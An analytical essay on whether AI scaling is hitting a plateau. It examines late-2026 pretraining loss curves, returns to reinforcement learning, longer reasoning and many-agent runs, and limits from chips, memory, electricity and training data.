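Returns to pretraining have diminished since the first language model, so diminishing returns alone are little evidence of a plateau. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a very short note, proposes reserving the phrase for results worse than the known scaling laws predict. If loss follows the predicted curve, the developer knows what the next improvement will cost and can decide whether to pay for it. If loss is above the curve, something has gone wrong that more compute may not fix, such as a shortage of good data or an instability that appears only in very large runs.

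A developer can check this by training a series of small models, fitting the formula to their losses, and comparing its prediction with the large model's loss. Outsiders rarely can, and even the developer needs a reliable formula. For a model the size of Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97, a difference as large as the reduction in loss from ten times the compute. Someone who trusted the original constants could have mistaken a normal result for evidence that scaling had stopped working.

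The form of the formula could also be revised. *Skaling* (2026) uses separate exponents for model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula does, but combines the two as Kaplan's earlier formula did. In one set of tests, its error on the furthest extrapolations was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. In another, the two formulas were about equally accurate at that distance. If a training run far larger than any before it does modestly worse than predicted, that is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

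The constants also describe only one way of training. Better methods or cleaner data move a developer to a lower curve, where returns still diminish but from a better starting point. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less pretraining compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up tenfold and beat every public base model on perplexity. Under the corrected formula, a 50-fold gain in efficiency would halve the reducible loss without extra chips.

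### Announcements of a wall, 2022 to 2026

In the March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, and that the measures that improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. The first point is correct, but progress did not stall in the following year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and predicted text noticeably better than GPT-3.5.

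The next round of claims came from inside the industry. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg described similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "there is no wall".

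OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time, and developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming, and within months OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model from its API. Many commentators took this as proof that pretraining had reached its limit.

The loss data that OpenAI published in November 2026 support the narrower conclusion that returns from pretraining had diminished but not stopped. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4.5 stood out from the other models of 2023 to 2025, and its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Making the model bigger had therefore improved its text prediction. If scaling had stopped working entirely, GPT-4.5 would have been no better than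 GPT-4. It was a poor product because the improvement cost so much and because reinforcement learning was giving more for the money.

Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview, calling 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and saying that the field was returning to an age of research, but now with big computers. Within months, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly again. New ideas may well have caused much of the fall, which would fit Sutskever's expectation that progress would come from them.

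The most recent announcement is also the most awkwardly timed. Stanford University's AI100 project asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. As Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports, the third assessment came out on 10 November 2026. The panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but wrote that new high-quality data were running short and that compute for the leading models cost too much. It expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Twelve days later OpenAI published the numbers that showed its fastest improvement in pretraining for years. The panel's concerns about data and cost could still be right about the years ahead, but the slowdown had not yet arrived. (The panel did warn that its report would be out of date by the time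 anyone read it.)

### The loss curves of late 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and released the figures as a first step even though they help competitors. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column below converts each into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean).

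| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI measured these numbers on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they are much lower than those in the Chinchilla example and cannot be compared with them.

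Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and colleagues left out an unreleased internal OpenAI model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

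The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the change of direction. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The early line therefore averages one large step and a long stretch in which hardly anything changed apart from GPT-4.5. Dividing by such a small slope makes the ratio very sensitive to how the line is fitted. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

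Raschka took the chart as support for a view he had held since 2025, that pretraining was boring but had not plateaued. That is clearly right for 2026, but for the years before, the chart is closer to a plateau than he allows. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Whatever the cause, the loss of OpenAI's main models barely changed in that time.

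Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports METR's assessment that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different datasets, so the two curves don't show which company has the lower loss.

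METR researchers noted on 5 December that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. They tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that this skill can raise test scores while barely changing the loss. Kaplan makes a similar point about large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly improved capability but hardly reduced loss. OpenAI's loss alone would therefore have been a poor guide to its models' progress. The loss nearly plateaued from 2023 to 2025, while the models improved quickly, and then fell much faster in 2026, while the indexes continued on trend.

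### Explanations for the faster fall

AI may have begun to speed up pretraining research, though this is a more plausible explanation for the later models of 2026 than for the break itself. Agents can now write training code, run experiments and search for better methods, and gains in efficiency directly lower the loss. If this explains the break, the fall could continue or get faster as the agents improve. But a model released in March 2026 would have started its main training run months earlier, using methods that researchers had chosen even earlier, when agents were considerably weaker. Pachocki also thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not see the 2026 fall as that avalanche.

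gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller account and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its problems, the company could apply all the ordinary improvements that people had found in the meantime and use the much larger supply of chips that it had built up. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a further large training run of three or four months.

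The scaling formula can show whether such a catch-up would be big enough, but the answer depends on E, the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company knows. With Chinchilla's exponents, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 5 times the effective compute if E were 0.3, about 13 times if it were 0.5, and about 40 times if it were 0.6. These estimates are rough because the exponents come from small models trained on general text. But compute for the leading models has grown fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years, and better methods have multiplied the effect of that compute. Two years of delayed progress could therefore account for the whole drop in loss without any help from AI.

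The fall might also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, do not all split it the same way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 250. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 1.0. If the other uses 220 longer tokens, its loss is 1.14. OpenAI changed to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. Such an error would make the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were, hiding real progress in 2024 and making the early line too flat. It could not cause a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

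Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the dataset. OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have put more code into their training data in recent years, so models may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text. The held-out sample is also small, as OpenAI admits.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly tests Ord's objection. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on three mixtures of text (code, web pages and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Loss on the three mixtures was strongly correlated, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well too. This weakens the objection, but the models came from other companies,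 and OpenAI's choice of training data could be unusual. A more specific version of the objection would also still hold if OpenAI's recent models had written some of the held-out code, because their successors might predict that style easily.

Each explanation has different implications for data that developers could release:

| Explanation | Loss against training compute | Loss per character on other text | Other developers | Loss in 2027 |
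|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Falls below the old curve | Falls much as it does on code | Speed up too | Keeps falling quickly |
| Delayed research and more compute | Partly follows the old curve, partly falls below it | Falls much as it does on code | Little change | Slows once the backlog is used up |
| Artefact of tokenizer or dataset | Depends on the dataset | Small break or none | No break on their own data | Unclear |

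The most useful release would be the chart Raschka asks for, with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. It would show how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods. To show who found those methods, OpenAI would also have to say when each major improvement was discovered and how much of the work agents did. OpenAI could address Ord's worry more easily by reporting loss per character on books, web pages and code from outside the company, since it would only have to run its existing models on new text.

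Anthropic's curve is some evidence that a backlog at OpenAI does not explain all of the acceleration, because Anthropic had no comparable flat stretch and may also have sped up. The two curves are consistent with a smaller acceleration at both companies, with catching up accounting for most of OpenAI's sharp break. AI assistance could have caused the shared acceleration, but so could faster growth in the supply of chips.

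The catch-up explanation will be easier to judge in 2027, because a backlog eventually runs out. At the rate since February 2026, OpenAI's models would go from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

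## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer thinking

GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the two had about the same pretraining loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, almost all of OpenAI's progress between those models came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The chance of a plateau therefore depends heavily on how long these methods keep improving models.

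### How reinforcement learning adds ability

RL on checkable tasks starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The process then repeats with the slightly changed model.

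Reinforcement learning doesn't require showing the model how to solve problems. Some of the model's attempts happen to include checking a result or going back after a mistake, and because these attempts succeed more often, training makes those habits more common. Small gains in reliability matter a lot on long problems. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it does so 82% of the time.

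If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. RL therefore needs a base model that can already solve the problem occasionally.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3, and released the two less than a month apart. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3.

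### Buying accuracy with inference compute

A trained model can use extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on earlier ones. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) tested how well models do without this reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems immediately, its 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes. On METR's software tasks, where it could reason and use tools, its horizon was about 5 hours. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large. Repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved the immediate answers, perhaps because the model could do more computation before replying.

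Another option is to try the same problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one correct answer, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make it almost certain. But something, such as a proof checker or software tests, has to pick out the correct answer. Without such a check, developers often take the most common answer, which is wrong if the model usually makes the same mistake.

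Agents can also divide the work and share their findings. For the August result on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents, and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

The gain on ordinary tests is much smaller. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more compute on each question. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version outscored the standard one by 0.5 points for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so no single gap is strong evidence, but the gaps seem to be widening. Three points is two to three months of progress at the recent rate.

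### Models with the same loss and different scores

Kaplan's post of 4 December compares models whose pretraining was about equally good. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the values, including scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
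| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

On AECI, o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, but scored 12 points below o3. It was still 10 points ahead of GPT-4o, so better pretraining probably helped too.

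These comparisons can't separate RL from longer thinking, because o3 had more of both. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* adds that OpenAI probably also fine-tuned its reasoning models on high-quality data. Claude 3.6, Anthropic's October 2024 update, lacked the extended thinking that arrived with 3.7, but it still scored 3 points more than its predecessor at the same loss. Training after pretraining can therefore help even without long reasoning, though most of the Claude gain came with 3.7.

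### Why the gains might run out

Toby Ord set out the main case for diminishing returns in 2025. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts showing that accuracy rose by roughly equal steps with each tenfold increase in compute, for both RL and inference. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord compared the two and found that RL gave much less for the same increase. According to his paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, each tenfold increase in RL compute is worth half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

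Developers could afford such increases at first because they had spent so little on RL. If RL costs 5% as much as pretraining, as it did for R1, multiplying RL spending by ten raises the total training bill by less than half. The next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by four, and the one after that by more than eight. xAI's launch charts for Grok 4, in July 2025, already showed about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

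Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that the improvement at a fixed reasoning length is too small to drive AI progress. If he is right, further gains will mostly require more tokens per answer. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens, an answer that used to cost ten cents will cost ten dollars.

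Ord's other essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, offers a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model predicts every token and the algorithm can correct each prediction, which the essay estimates provides about 3 bits of information per token. In RL, a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. The first version of R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. On these figures, R1 got at least 36,000 times less information per token from RL than from pretraining.

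Longer attempts make this worse. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If capability also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the lengthening alone would halve the return on each tenfold increase in RL compute. If both assumptions hold, this could explain Ord's gap between RL and inference.

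But some bits are more valuable than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is about spelling, names and the habits of particular writers, while a score on a hard problem relates directly to the ability the developer wants to improve. Progress in pretraining can also raise the returns to RL, because a better base model succeeds more often on hard problems, which makes each attempt more informative.

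### Training curves with a ceiling

Accuracy cannot rise with the logarithm of compute forever, because it cannot exceed 100%. In October 2025 Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They fitted this curve to the success rate R on problems held back from training:

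R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on RL. M is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how abruptly the curve rises. If B is 1, a run with ten times M achieves 91% of the possible gain and a run with a hundred times M achieves 99%, so further compute can add only the remaining 1%.

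This ceiling applies to one model trained in one way. Many of the design choices the team tested changed only how quickly a run approached the ceiling, but larger models and models that could write longer attempts had higher ceilings. Part of the flattening may also come from the problem set becoming too easy, as with any benchmark. The curve is useful mainly as a warning, because a developer can estimate the ceiling early in a run and change the method before spending the rest of the budget. The team successfully predicted the later results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run this way.

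### Progress since Ord's essays

Capability scores kept rising at about the same rate after mid-2025, which suggests that the easy gains had not run out. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's time horizons show no slowdown either.

Ord could reply that models kept improving because they used more tokens, as he expected in the essay. The two versions of R1 suggest that this cannot explain all of the improvement. From the first to the second, tokens per AIME problem nearly doubled and the ECI score rose by 2.3 points. Even if longer reasoning caused all of that gain, improving by 14 points a year this way alone would require nearly sixty times as many tokens every year. The error ranges of the two R1 scores overlap, so the true multiple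 could be much lower. Still, it seems unlikely that longer answers account for most of the progress since.

Small models have also caught up with older large ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146.3 in March 2026, less than a point below o3, which was eleven months older. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion weights for each token, scored 145.0 in April. These scores don't account for how many tokens the models needed, but each token takes far less computation than in a large model. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Performance that needs expensive reasoning today may therefore be cheap in a year or two, although the newest abilities will still be expensive.

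One reason is that developers can train a model on the results of another model's long reasoning. Once a model has found a correct solution, every token of it can serve as a training example, so the next model gets far more than one bit of information from it. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. For a model with 32 billion weights, this worked considerably better than applying RL to it directly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a similar method in a loop. It searched through possible moves, and its neural network learned to predict the result of the search, which made the next search better. Such a loop needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones, such as the rules of Go or a proof checker.

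Greenblatt's test without written reasoning gives some evidence that models are absorbing these skills. The horizon for immediate answers doubled about every nine months. That is slower than the overall trend, so Ord is probably right that longer reasoning matters more, but doubling every nine months is still a substantial improvement.

The timing of the speed-up differs between companies. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning model. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. After each change, progress continued in a roughly straight line. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL gave both companies the same one-time boost at different times, raising their rate of progress without making it accelerate further. On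 this account, the effect was less dramatic than a compounding acceleration, but OpenAI's faster rate lasted well beyond the first cheap increases in RL.

### Adding more agents

Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents brings only small gains. The formula for repeated attempts supports this when the problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving one problem, a 1% chance of solving the next, a 0.1% chance of solving a third, and so on. Ten agents will probably solve the first problem, a hundred will probably solve the first two, and a thousand will probably solve the first three. Each tenfold increase in agents adds about one solved problem. Real agents do worse if they are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

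The same arithmetic is much more favourable to someone who cares only about the third problem, because going from ten agents to a thousand raises the chance of solving it from 1% to 63%. More agents can therefore produce impressive results on individual problems even when the average gain is small.

OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow is the largest example. Ten thousand agents worked on it and wrote about 13 million tokens each. One agent at the same speed would have needed about a hundred years to write as much. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and ten million dollars, and that the computing cost OpenAI about one million dollars. That is a lot to spend on one answer, though not on the answer to such a famous problem. OpenAI has since said that the same model resolved more than 100 other open problems.

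The result doesn't show how much each extra agent contributed. OpenAI has not reported what a thousand agents would have achieved, and a better model might have needed far fewer agents. Human guidance can also replace some of the searching. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for about a year, and in August they proved similar results for two related systems of fluid equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. If the agents started with a useful hint, the run is weaker evidence of what many agents can do without human guidance.

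Extra agents also help much less when people have to check the results. Translating the fluid proof into Lean and checking it took 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira already had a backlog of results to review, so more agents would mainly have added to it.

Naam is therefore probably right about the average return, and the small advantage of OpenAI's Pro models supports his view. But this shows diminishing returns, not a plateau. If the cost of running an agent fell tenfold in a year, the same budget would pay for ten times as many agents and would continue to bring harder problems within reach.

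### METR's explanation for the missing break

METR's note of 5 December, by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, suggests that differences in how well models use long outputs could explain why the capability indices did not follow the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. As Techkoll reports, the ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so this skill affects the scores. The note says that the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has varied across OpenAI's models over time. METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports.

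The explanation fits the equal-loss comparisons from before 2026 very well, but it is harder to apply to 2026. If better pretraining was adding more to scores than before, and total scores kept growing at the old rate, something else must have been adding less. That could be the slowdown in returns to RL that Ord predicted, hidden by improvements in the base models.

A rough comparison is consistent with this. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by about 0.03 and the ECI score rose by 9 points. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, loss fell by a similar amount, judging by the models whose loss they matched, but the score rose by only 5 points. However, the first two models came out nine months apart and the last two only four, so other improvements had less time to contribute to the second gain.

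Other explanations are less worrying. OpenAI may have used its better base models to reach the same scores with fewer tokens, which would make the models cheaper without raising the index. The models' loss may also have fallen faster on OpenAI's code than on the material that matters for the tests.

Developers could distinguish these explanations by testing each model at several fixed limits on output tokens. If better pretraining was contributing more in 2026, scores at a very short limit should have started to rise faster. If returns to longer reasoning were falling, the extra points models gain from a long limit should have stopped growing from one model to the next.

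## Limits on chips, power, data and money

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all use more computing power every year, so a shortage of chips, electricity or money would slow all three. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes from higher spending and better hardware. According to Epoch AI, spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year.

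The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That matches 70% annual growth in the largest buyers' capital spending, combined with the same 49% annual improvement in hardware (1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5). Leading developers can outpace the supply only by taking a larger share of it or by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the supply.

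### How a 2024 forecast has fared

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered limits from power, chip production, data and a "latency wall", which arises because training steps must run one after another and each takes some minimum time. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reports that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

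So far, training compute has grown roughly in line with the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is 25 times the compute used for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. Developers have not published figures for their 2026 models, so larger runs have probably taken place. Compute would have to grow threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach the forecast by the end of 2030.

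No existing data centre is large enough for such a run. The usual unit of AI computing power is the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days, ten times Grok 4's total. The forecast run would need 39 such sites for the same period. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace one site would be big enough around the end of 2029. But Meta plans for its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean a doubling about every 11 months from now. Unless someone builds a larger site sooner, the developer would have to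 link several sites or wait until about 2031.

A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Chips and memory

Growth in chip supply has already slowed once, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in the figures. By contrast, the computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

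Memory is probably the nearest limit. An AI chip needs fast memory beside the processor to hold the model's weights and the text it is processing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (reported in Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14%.

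Diverting memory from phones to AI has helped so far, but it can't continue for long. If AI already takes half of the memory produced, taking the rest would only double its supply, which equals nine months of growth at the recent rate for chips. After that, manufacturers would need new factories, which take years to build, or developers would have to do more with the same hardware. Developers have had some success with this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

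A one-time price rise from the memory shortage would only briefly delay growth in the chip supply. If memory became 50% more expensive and chip prices rose in line with the cost of components, chips would cost 32% more and a fixed budget would buy 24% fewer of them. At the recent growth rate, the supply would make up for this in less than four months. Memory would have to keep getting more expensive to lower the growth rate permanently.

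Serving customers may also leave fewer chips for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. According to Epoch AI, a study with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, found that training, experiments and serving customers each used roughly a third of AI's electricity. If customers' share rose to two thirds, the share left for training and experiments would halve. Developers could turn customers away instead, but they need the revenue to buy more chips.

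### Electricity and places to build

The world has enough electricity for AI to keep growing for some years, but often not where and when developers need it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needs of all AI chips in January at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected slightly less than 3% for 2030. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but the agency found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

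Developers can avoid waiting for a new grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, or by renting sites that are already connected. They can afford to pay a lot for this. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that energy was only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing a leading model, so tripling the price of electricity would add 4 to 12% to the total. Chips and other hardware made up 47 to 65%, and leaving them idle while waiting for a cheap grid connection costs far more than expensive power.

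Chips also deliver more computing per watt each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest site's power capacity doubles every ten months, while its computing capacity doubles every seven. The ratio of these growth rates implies that computing per watt improves by roughly 40% a year.

Local opposition makes it harder to find sites. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states and sided against the industry in nearly all, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

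Local opposition probably has little direct effect on compute. As an extreme case, suppose half of all new AI capacity is in the United States, opposition delays every new American site by six months, and the chips sit idle in the meantime. The world would then add 18% less capacity than it otherwise would, a setback of less than three months. The actual votes covered a few dozen places, and owners can send their chips elsewhere. State or national restrictions would have a much larger effect.

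### Human-written text

Bengio and colleagues say a shortage of data or energy could cause a plateau by 2030. If developers follow the scaling formulas and enlarge models and datasets by the same factor, increasing compute fivefold each year requires increasing the amount of text by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If datasets grew 2.2-fold a year from there, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in the summer of 2026, 300 trillion around the end of 2027, and 1,000 trillion in the middle of 2029.

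Training on the same text again works well up to a point. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

equivalent text = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e<sup>−r/15.4</sup>))

Training a model on the same text four times is worth about as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much unique text, so the repeated text is almost as useful as fresh material. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times the original text, and even unlimited passes are worth only 16.4 times. The models tested were small by current standards, so these figures may differ for large ones.

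Developers can stretch the supply of human text further with synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this for its 2025 model Kimi K2. It trained one version ten times on the same factual text, and another once on each of ten rewordings of that text. On a test of factual questions, the first version scored 23.8% and the second 28.9%. Rewording helps a model absorb facts already in the text, but it doesn't add new ones. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each generation of models is trained on the output of earlier ones, the models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original material. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping human text in the mix and discarding poor output.

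RL environments replace written examples of people doing tasks. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository with tests, where the model produces its own examples by attempting tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect that this kind of data may let developers get past the shortage of text fairly smoothly. But producing it takes compute, so a developer that runs out of text will need more chips. People also still have to collect examples or judge the results for work that a program cannot score.

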